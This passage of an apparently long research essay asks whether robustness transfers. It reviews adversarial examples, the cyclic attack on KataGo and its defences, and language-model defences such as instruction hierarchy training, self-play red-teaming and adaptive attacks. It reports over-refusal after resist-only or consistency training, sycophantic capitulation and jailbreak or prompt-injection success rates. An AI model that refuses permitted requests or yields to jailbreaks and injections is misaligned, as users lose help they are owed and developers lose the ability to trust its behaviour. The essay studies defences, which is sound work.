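Here $\theta$ is the average picture of the first class, made up of numbers about 1 in size. The term $z$ is random noise, and $\sigma$ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. For a large picture, the noise in any single number is much bigger than the signal. A classifier can still reach 99% accuracy after seeing one labelled example. It multiplies each number in a new picture by the matching number in the example and adds up the results. The signal adds up to about $d$, while most of the noise cancels out.

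An attacker who can move every number by $\varepsilon$ stops the noise from cancelling. By choosing the direction of each move, the attacker can shift the total by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the template's absolute values. With one example, each of those values is mostly noise of size $d^{1/4}$, so the shift is about $\varepsilon d^{5/4}$, which exceeds the signal when $d$ is large. Averaging $n$ examples into the template divides its noise by $\sqrt{n}$. Leaving out constants, the classifier withstands the attack if

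$$\varepsilon\, d\cdot\frac{d^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n}} < d \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n > \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any classifier gets about half of the attacked pictures wrong, as bad as guessing. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy however large the picture is, but the number needed for resistance doubles when the picture has four times as many numbers.

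Their experiments on CIFAR10 fitted this account. An adversarially trained classifier withstood attacks on nearly all of its training pictures but on only 47% of new ones, though it correctly labelled about 87% of new pictures when they were unaltered. More training pictures may not fix everything, since *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that extra data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers on unaltered pictures.

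The theorem is about how hard resistance is to learn, not how well it transfers. But if resistance has to be trained separately in each domain, a developer would have to collect the extra data again every time.

A change of design can sometimes replace the extra data. In a second toy problem, every number in a picture is either −1 or +1. Simple linear classifiers again need many more examples to resist attack, but if the classifier first rounds each altered number to −1 or +1, one example is enough. Rounding is comparable to Anderson's compiler, which removes a whole class of bugs at once. It works well on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white. But the digit classifier in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments had learned something close to rounding, and this gave it no protection against concentrated changes.

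The proof also helps explain why one attack often fools several models. Its attacker uses one fixed change for each class, regardless of the classifier. Any classifier trained on too little data will fail, because the data didn't contain enough information to resist that change. An attack that works on two classifiers may therefore exploit something neither of them learned. Similar language models likewise share weaknesses to jailbreaks.

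### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human professional. It was the strongest open-source Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues began the experiments reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see or change its weights.

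The first attack got KataGo to pass its turn too early. Wang and colleagues blocked it with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough for it to play well above human level, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. The attacker played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

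KataGo's developer suggested a cause in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The network had probably learned a simple method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, one that is right in more than 99.9% of positions. Practice games almost never contained the exceptions, so training didn't push the network to learn a better one.

### Three defences against the cyclic attack

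In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because the programs are superhuman, the attacker can make only legal moves, and people can easily teach a beginner to avoid the ring trap. The researchers tested three defences, first against the original attacker and then against attackers trained to beat the defended program.

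| Program | Original attacker wins | New attacker wins (4,096 positions per move) | New attacker wins (65,536 positions per move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence | 97% | – | – |
| Practice from ring positions | 0% | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few percent | 59% | 42% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% | – | 78% |

In December 2022, KataGo's developer introduced the first defence, which was to start well under 1% of its practice games from boards that already contained rings. By May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website that presents the attack research, the defended KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games even without looking ahead. Tseng and colleagues then retrained attackers against later versions. The one in the table won by making KataGo build a larger, more oblong ring. Another exploited a different weakness, in which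 KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but fewer when KataGo examined more.

In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that attacker, for nine rounds. The final program withstood all the attackers it had trained against but lost to the next attacker trained to beat it. *Beyond the Board* (2024), their summary of the work, says the robustness "does not transfer to unseen adversaries". The training also made the program weaker at ordinary Go, and the undefended KataGo won 66% of the games between them.

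The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points on the board, with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against the new program when the program examined 512 positions per move, but a retrained attacker won 78% even when the program searched far more. The old network type was therefore probably not the sole cause of the vulnerability. The result is weaker evidence of how much computation such attacks need, because the attacker's training used more than four times as much as the program's. *Adversarial policies in Go* also describes the transformer program as "just shy of superhuman" when it examined 32,768 positions per move.

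Apart from the two-stone gift, the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. They differed in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it, and people found them all about equally easy to avoid. The defended programs had learned to recognize particular rings but not what makes a ring dangerous, so they failed against variations of a known tactic, which is an easier test than a new tactic or a new domain.

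The defences still helped. At 4,096 positions per move, the best attacker's success rate fell from 97% to 75% with the first defence and to 59% with the second, while the original attacker's fell almost to zero. About a quarter of the first defence's gain, and about two fifths of the second's, therefore carried over to the new attackers. These transfer ratios are probably lower than the ideal experiment would give, because the new attackers had trained against the defended programs.

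Searching more positions also helped against attacks not seen in training. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round program when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. More search plays a role similar to the extra reasoning that helped language models keep their answers on logic puzzles, though in Go it made the strongest attacks less successful without stopping them.

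The defender had one advantage during the nine rounds, because finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. But nobody knows how many attacks that would take, and the attacker trained after the nine rounds needed only 5% of the defended program's total computation.

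### Later results in Go and other games

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a better result by mixing the two types of network. They trained both a standard and a mixed network on a million human games, with no examples of the attack. In games that started from 24 boards already containing ring patterns, the original attacker beat the standard network 70.4% of the time and the mixed one 23.9%. The mixed network was also better at ordinary Go, so general skill and resistance improved together here. However, they didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and the pure transformer had also done well against the original attacker before losing to a retrained one.

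Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a population of opponents as another way to make agents robust. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of such methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. Agents trained this way were generally harder to exploit than one trained in the single-player game, but a newly trained attacker learned to beat each of them in more than half of its games.

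Complete resistance is possible in principle. Two-player games such as poker have a Nash equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained agents on two simplified forms of poker, both small enough for a computer to calculate that strategy. In the larger one, the agents came close to breaking even against the equilibrium strategy, though an attacker trained specifically against them might still have found weaknesses. Go also has an optimal strategy, but the game is far too large for anyone to compute it.

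### Do attackers generalize?

The failed defences in Go support the idea that resistance generalizes poorly, but they don't show that skill at attacking generalizes well, because each successful attacker had trained against the program it beat.

When Wang and colleagues ran their attacker against other superhuman programs without retraining it, its win rate fell from 97% to 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The attacker loses to amateurs, so winning any games against these programs is remarkable, but the size of the drop shows that its skill was at least as narrow as the defenders' resistance.

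The idea behind the attack transferred much better than the attacking program did. Human experts learned the ring strategy from the attacker's games and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without help from a computer. The other programs evidently shared KataGo's weakness, but they responded differently to the attacker's moves, so the attacker couldn't lead them into the trap, whereas people could adjust their moves to each program.

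Adapting the attacker to the transformer program also took fairly little compute, about 410 GPU-days compared with about 2,220 for the original. Having already learned one version of the attack seems to have helped, though the transformer program was weaker than KataGo and may have been easier to beat.

*AlphaExploitem* suggests that an attacker can learn to exploit a wider range of opponents by practising on many of them. Its poker agent learned to exploit weak players and won more from each of them than a standard agent did. At least some of the tests used the kind of opponent the agent had practised against, so the result is better evidence that one agent can handle a range of opponents than that its skill transfers to new ones.

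A language model that tries to persuade is probably more like the human experts than like the Go attackers. It starts with knowledge of many subjects and tactics, and it can change its approach when the target responds unexpectedly. The Go attackers started with almost no general ability, so they are a poor guide to how well persuasion skill transfers, but a better one to what happens when a persuader can practise against a copy of its target.

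### How far the comparison with persuasion holds

A slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so an image classifier should always ignore the alteration. In persuasion, some of what the other side says is true and relevant, and ignoring all of it would be blanket refusal. A target of persuasion therefore faces a harder problem than an image classifier does, and the classifier results may make resistance to persuasion look easier than it is.

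Go is closer to persuasion than image classification is, because a player can't ignore the opponent's moves and has to judge which are real threats and which are bait. KataGo did this better than any person in ordinary games but still failed when an opponent searched for its mistakes. High average ability therefore doesn't guarantee resistance, although more able language models were generally harder to jailbreak.

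The experiments also gave attackers an unusual advantage, since they could practice against a frozen copy of the defender as often as they liked. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can do the same, but someone trying to persuade a person can't.

Language models could develop more general resistance than Go programs because they can use explanations. A person can explain the ring trap to a beginner in a few sentences, and the beginner will then avoid rings of every shape. KataGo could not use such an explanation and had to learn from examples, one variation after another. A language model can read a description of a tactic and may be able to recognize versions of it that were absent from its training.

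## Training methods meant to make resistance carry over

To avoid patching one weakness at a time, researchers have trained language models in more general habits, such as comparing two answers, ignoring irrelevant pressure or checking who gave an instruction. None of them has run both halves of the ideal experiment, but several have tested their models on questions, tactics or attackers absent from training.

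### Training a model to accept good suggestions too

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) developed Persuasion-Balanced Training in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. It starts with two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, discussing trivia questions with known answers. The models first answer independently, then take turns as persuader and target. The persuader writes three versions of its message, one appealing to logic, one to emotion and one to credibility, and the target writes an accepting reply and a resistant one. This creates a tree of conversations, and each branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

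Each message $y$ gets a point if its answer is correct, plus the scores of the messages $c(y)$ that directly follow it:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in c(y)} s(y')$$

Suppose one model correctly says that Shirley Bassey is the only singer to record three James Bond themes, and the other says Paul McCartney. If the first model gives in, its reply scores 0. If it insists on Bassey, and two of the other model's three follow-ups then agree, its reply scores 3. When the first model's original answer is wrong, the same rule favours giving in.

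Pairs of alternative replies with different scores become the training data. The trained model first learns to imitate the better replies, and then goes through direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_w$ is the better reply and $y_l$ is the worse one. $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to a reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it assigned before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss falls as the better reply becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The trees contained more examples of justified resistance than of justified acceptance, so the researchers discarded the surplus.

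They also trained models on only one kind of example. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B ended up with the right answer on new trivia questions. The last column gives $k + c - 1$, using these rates as $k$ and $c$, which is zero for a model that can't tell good suggestions from bad ones.

| Training | After a bad suggestion | After a good suggestion | $k + c - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 0.16 |
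| Only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% | 0.08 |
| Only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | −0.36 |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 0.49 |

Training a model only to resist persuasion rewards it for resisting every time, and this almost destroyed the model's openness to correction. It scored worse than a model that never changes its mind, probably because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions at all. With balanced data, a model can't do well by always resisting or always accepting persuasion, so it has to compare its own answer with the proposed one.

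Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tested resistance on other sets of general-knowledge questions, with a persuader arguing for a false answer over several rounds. Balanced training reduced how often the 70B model adopted the false answer from 61% to 23%. This is a 63% reduction, compared with a 57% reduction in errors after bad suggestions on the trivia questions, so essentially all of the gain transferred in proportional terms. The comparison is rough because the tests used different persuaders.

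The gain was smaller on questions less like trivia. On two sets of questions people typed into a search engine, the rate fell from 76% to 10% and from 57% to 16%. It fell from 72% to 37% on yes/no questions, and only from 38% to 28% on questions about popular misconceptions.

The benefit also carried over fully to commonsense reasoning, a new kind of question. When an untrained 70B model discussed these questions with an untrained 8B model, their accuracy afterwards was 5.3 points lower if the 70B model went first, because the weaker model then got the first chance to change the stronger one's answer. With a trained 70B model, the order made a difference of 0.8 points. On trivia, the training had cut the same gap from about 6 points to 2. However, team accuracy is an indirect measure of resistance.

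The trained model seems to have learned to decide whether to switch answers by comparing the probabilities it gives to its own answer and to the alternative. Using only these probabilities, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether the 8B version would switch. How confident either side sounded made no significant difference. A model can apply this rule to any subject, but the rule works only where the model's probabilities are a good guide to the truth. Resistance trained this way should therefore carry over only to subjects the model knows.

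### The same training on knowledge and safety questions

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, found a result that fits this prediction. They used 1,300 multiple-choice questions from 13 professional subjects and 946 safety questions with one safe answer each. When a model first answered correctly, it received three rounds of misleading persuasion, and when it first answered wrongly, it received three rounds of correction. The messages used seven approaches, including evidence, expert endorsement, emotion and plain repetition.

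For their method, Holistic DPO, GPT-4o mini wrote ideal replies that refuted the misleading messages and accepted the corrections. A resist-only version left out the examples of accepting corrections. The researchers also tried prompting the model to be cautious and critical but to accept correct information. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B after three rounds.

| | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: corrections accepted | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: corrections accepted |
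|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Cautious prompt | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Resist-only DPO | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Holistic DPO | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

The resist-only version rejected almost all corrections on safety questions, so it looks like the best defence only if corrections are ignored. Holistic DPO avoided this problem, but it helped much more on safety than on knowledge. The model's score on the measure $k + c - 1$ rose from −0.23 to 0.56 on safety but only from 0.02 to 0.16 on knowledge.

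A likely reason is that the model could learn to recognize a safe answer but couldn't learn the knowledge needed for 13 professions. Its accuracy before any persuasion rose from 72% to 89% on the safety questions and stayed at about 37% on the knowledge questions. The experiment doesn't measure transfer between domains, because both domains and all seven approaches were in the training data and only the test questions were new. But it shows that even balanced training may do little where the model lacks knowledge. In those cases, more knowledge might help more than further practice at resisting.

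### Adversarial training and the price of an attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested adversarial training on language models of very different sizes, ranging in one family from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They turned most of the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, which made it clear when an attack had succeeded. The attacks added a short string of text, often gibberish, to make the classifier change a correct answer.

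In each round of training, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

How well the resistance transferred depended on how the attack changed. Models of every size that were trained against a strong gradient-based attack also resisted a weaker attack that built its string differently. The original attack put the string at the end of the text. When the attacker moved it to a point 90% of the way through, large spam classifiers kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the very beginning, the training didn't reliably help models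 of any size.

Larger models thus generalized further, but their resistance still didn't carry over when the same kind of attack moved to the start of the text. The spam classifiers had the same job throughout, so their resistance failed to transfer to a new tactic rather than to a new domain.

Howe and colleagues also compared the computing costs of attack and defence. Let $D$ be the computation spent on adversarial training and $A$ the computation an attacker then needs to succeed 2% of the time. Their results for spam roughly follow

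$$A = cD^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If the developer doubles $D$, the attacker has to multiply $A$ by only $2^s$, which is less than 2. With an invented value of $s = 0.5$, a hundredfold increase in training would require the attacker to increase $A$ tenfold. The exponent was even lower for attacks that differed from those in training.

This supports the worry that influence will outpace resistance, with two qualifications. Larger models had a higher $c$, so if developers keep increasing both size and adversarial training, attacks could eventually require more compute than defence. The exponent also compares how fast each side's compute grows, not how much each side uses in total. A developer trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments had to run a new search for every piece of text.

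### Answering as if the pressure were absent

Consistency training relies on the fact that a model often behaves well until someone applies pressure. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's response to a plain question or request, then added a user's wrong opinion or a jailbreak and trained the model to give the same response. In a second version, they trained the model's internal activity, rather than its words, to match what it had been without the addition.

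To reduce sycophancy, they trained the models on three sets of questions and tested them on a fourth that covered many academic subjects. Gemma 3 4B avoided the user's wrong answer 62% of the time before training and 74% afterwards, with no loss of accuracy on the plain questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only from 86% to 89%. The resistance carried over to new questions, though the user applied the same kind of pressure in training and testing.

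The effect on jailbreaks was much larger. Training on about a thousand examples cut the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 68% to 3% on one new set of harmful requests and from 47% to 8% on another. The tests mixed familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, and only combined results were reported, so part of this gain may come from the model recognizing familiar attacks.

The method also made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse many more harmless requests that looked suspicious. The share it answered fell from 98% to 73% on one test and from 90% to 78% on another. Training the model's internal activity instead kept the share at 95% on the first test, but jailbreaks still worked 52% of the time on the set where the other method had cut their success rate to 3%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless but suspicious-looking requests to the training data would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

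Sycophancy and jailbreaks look like the same problem from this point of view, since in both cases the model should ignore something in the prompt. If training against one also reduced the other, that would be strong evidence for general resistance. But the researchers trained separate models for the two problems and tested each model only on the problem it was trained for.

Consistency training is also limited because the developer must decide in advance which additions to a prompt are irrelevant. A model shouldn't change its answer to an arithmetic problem just because the user states an opinion, but it has good reason to change a diagnosis when the user reports a new symptom. The sycophancy tests included only wrong suggestions, so they didn't measure whether the trained models also became less willing to accept correct ones.

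### Whose instructions take priority

Another approach teaches a model to check where an instruction comes from. OpenAI's models give priority to system messages from the company, then to the developer of an application, then to the user, and finally to text from tools such as web searches. In the version that Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used for training, $B_0$ is the set of all possible responses and $C_i$ is the set that satisfies the instructions from source $i$, counting from the top. The acceptable responses are then

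$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if any response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model follows a lower-priority instruction only when it is compatible with higher-priority ones. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) explains why this might generalize. Jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden instructions can all be cases of a low-priority source overriding a higher-priority one, so following this one rule could protect against all three.

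The OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5 Mini on deliberately simple tasks, each with a rule such as never revealing a PIN or always including the word "kiwi". Another model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule, tried them on the current version, and revised them. A short program then checked whether GPT-5 Mini had obeyed. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message had said was not confidential, and refusing those counted as a failure.

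The resistance carried over to quite different tasks. On a set of prompt injections designed to make an AI agent do things like send malicious emails, the failure rate fell from 56% to 0%. On a public test that also included prompt injections, it fell only from 12% to 9%. In conversations where users contradicted the system message, failures fell from 16% to 5%. The researchers had left jailbreaks out of the training because a program can't grade them reliably. Even so, when they put a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

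These results are probably the best evidence against the claim that resistance has to be trained separately in each domain, at least when resisting means keeping a rule. Training on PINs and banned words improved resistance to malicious emails and dangerous requests. GPT-5 Mini already followed the priorities 84% of the time on average, so the training may have strengthened an existing tendency rather than created one, but the improvement still extended to tasks the training didn't include.

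The examples of harmless requests were essential to limiting unnecessary refusals and keeping the model helpful. Without them, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7% instead of 94.1%, but the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77% to 61%. Even with them, the trained model did somewhat worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model dropped from 71% to 66%.

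Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success. These attackers broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 compared with 33). The researchers then trained another AI to attack the finished model. Its success rate started low but climbed throughout training.

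This method can't solve the whole problem of persuasion, because it lets the model ignore the quality of an argument. The model can refuse a web page's instruction to send an email, however persuasive, because web pages have no authority to give instructions. But a patient who insists on the wrong diagnosis isn't contradicting a higher-priority instruction, so the model still has to work out who is right. Persuasion through claims of expertise can also override the priorities in models already in use, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

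### Reasoning helps persuaders as well as targets

Letting the target reason before it answers needs no training on attacks, so any benefit should extend to many subjects. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Rambling?* with models that could switch their reasoning on or off. The models tried to persuade each other on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and the researchers counted only cases where the target started with the right answer. Reasoning reduced the rate at which targets adopted a wrong answer by 3.4 points on average when they saw only the persuader's final message, and by 10.4 points when they also saw the persuader's reasoning.

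But showing the persuaders' reasoning raised their success rate by 21 points on average, a larger effect. Much of the gain seems to have come from the added length. In a follow-up experiment, persuaders succeeded 46% of the time without their reasoning and 66% with it. Replacing the reasoning with the same amount of random text gave 62%, and repeating the conclusion gave 71%. A persuader can use repetition on any subject, and a target that has learned to look for errors in an argument will find none in random text.

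Zhao and colleagues found that targets paid most attention to conclusions and confident phrases, so they wrote a prompt asking the target to check for adversarial arguments. They report that it consistently improved resistance. The cautious prompt in the experiments with Llama 3.1 8B had much less effect on knowledge questions than on safety questions, which suggests that asking a model to check an argument helps only when the model is able to check it. The reasoning comparison, like the sycophancy tests, included only wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how often models would also reject valid corrections.

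### Learning to resist from a learning attacker

Training an attacker and a defender together could turn skill at influencing others into resistance. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both roles. The attacker disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look dangerous, and the defender responds without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. The defender loses points for helping with harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones.

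Liu and colleagues proved a safety guarantee for an idealized version of this game in which refusing always earns the defender zero and an unsafe answer earns less. If some prompt produced an unsafe answer, the attacker would use it every time, and the defender would do better by refusing. So when neither side can improve, no prompt produces an unsafe answer. Real training may not reach this point. A defender that refuses everything would also satisfy the guarantee, so the game has to include harmless requests.

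The researchers compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. For Qwen2.5 14B, the attack success rate on one set of disguised requests was 74% originally, 51% after training on fixed attacks and 37% after self-play. Both methods reduced the success rate on a collection of well-known human-written jailbreaks from 22% to between 10% and 11%. The trained model still answered 97% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 99% before.

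Resistance to new automated attackers improved less evenly. The success rate of a method that repeatedly rewrites a single message halved, from 22% to 11%. A method that plans a conversation of several turns still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. The training game had only one message per side, so resistance transferred poorly to longer conversations, the format most like human persuasion.

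Self-play also made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against an unchanging defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while with self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This is relevant to the claim that influence skill transfers, because a target that keeps improving may force a persuader to develop a wider range of tactics.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* against using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that readily writes harmful attacks is already unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains a different model for each role. The attacker earns a reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. It gets no reward for making the defender produce gibberish, which would be an easy way to win if every bad response counted.

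AdvGame reduced the success rate of the message-rewriting attack on Qwen2.5 7B from 45% to 7%. It also reduced the success rate of an attack that searches for effective strings of gibberish from 62% to 25%. AdvGame had trained only on readable attacks, so some of its resistance carried over to a very different kind. Against a model trained with Self-RedTeam, the rewriting attack succeeded much more often (37%) and the gibberish attack about as often (23%). After AdvGame training, Qwen still answered 94% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, but Llama 3.1 8B went from answering 99% of them to 70%.

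AdvGame's success came only partly from using an attacker that kept learning. With that attacker, the attack success rate on one set of disguised requests fell from 70% to 9%. It still fell to 17% with an attacker that learned the required format but did not get better at attacking. Changing how an AI judge scored the responses made a bigger difference, as the rate was 31% when the judge rated each response separately instead of comparing two.

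These experiments suggest that an attacker's skill helps the defender mainly by supplying better training examples. The defender doesn't need to be able to attack. The model fine-tuned on persuasive dialogues went on to give away most of its money, so persuasive skill doesn't necessarily bring resistance.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

Most of the encouraging figures for these methods come from tests in which attackers did not tailor their attacks to the defence, and such tests can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences, including some that had trained models on earlier attacks, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

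A result such as 0% on a fixed set of prompt injections is therefore weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. The human attackers and the trained attacker in OpenAI's study were a better test, and both still found attacks that worked.

Some of the resistance may still have transferred, even though adaptive attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers a great deal of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much harder it made the attack. The attackers also adapted to each defence, as in Go, so their success isn't evidence that attacking skill transfers.

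The table compares the methods on tests that differed from their training, where such tests exist. Failures are wrong answers adopted, rules broken or successful attacks, depending on the study, so the figures can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Method and model | What was new in the test | Failures before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion-Balanced Training, Llama 3.1 70B | Other general-knowledge question sets | 61% → 23% | None found; right answers after good suggestions rose from 62% to 69% |
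| Holistic DPO, Llama 3.1 8B | Only the individual questions | Knowledge 97% → 74%; safety 94% → 14% | Corrections accepted: knowledge 99% → 89%; safety 72% → 70% |
| Adversarial training, spam classifiers | Attack text moved to the beginning | No reliable improvement | Usually none on ordinary text |
| Consistency training, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Other harmful requests and some new jailbreaks | 68% → 3% | Harmless requests answered: 98% → 73% |
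| Instruction priority, GPT-5 Mini | Prompt injections | 56% → 0% on one test; 12% → 9% on another | Win rate in ordinary conversation: 71% → 66% |
| Reasoning first, several models | No resistance training; many academic subjects | 3 to 10 points lower | Not measured |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5 14B | New automated attackers | One message 22% → 11%; several turns 76% → 66% | Harmless requests answered: 99% → 97% |
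| AdvGame, Qwen2.5 7B | New automated attackers | Readable messages 45% → 7%; gibberish 62% → 25% | Harmless requests answered: 100% → 94% |
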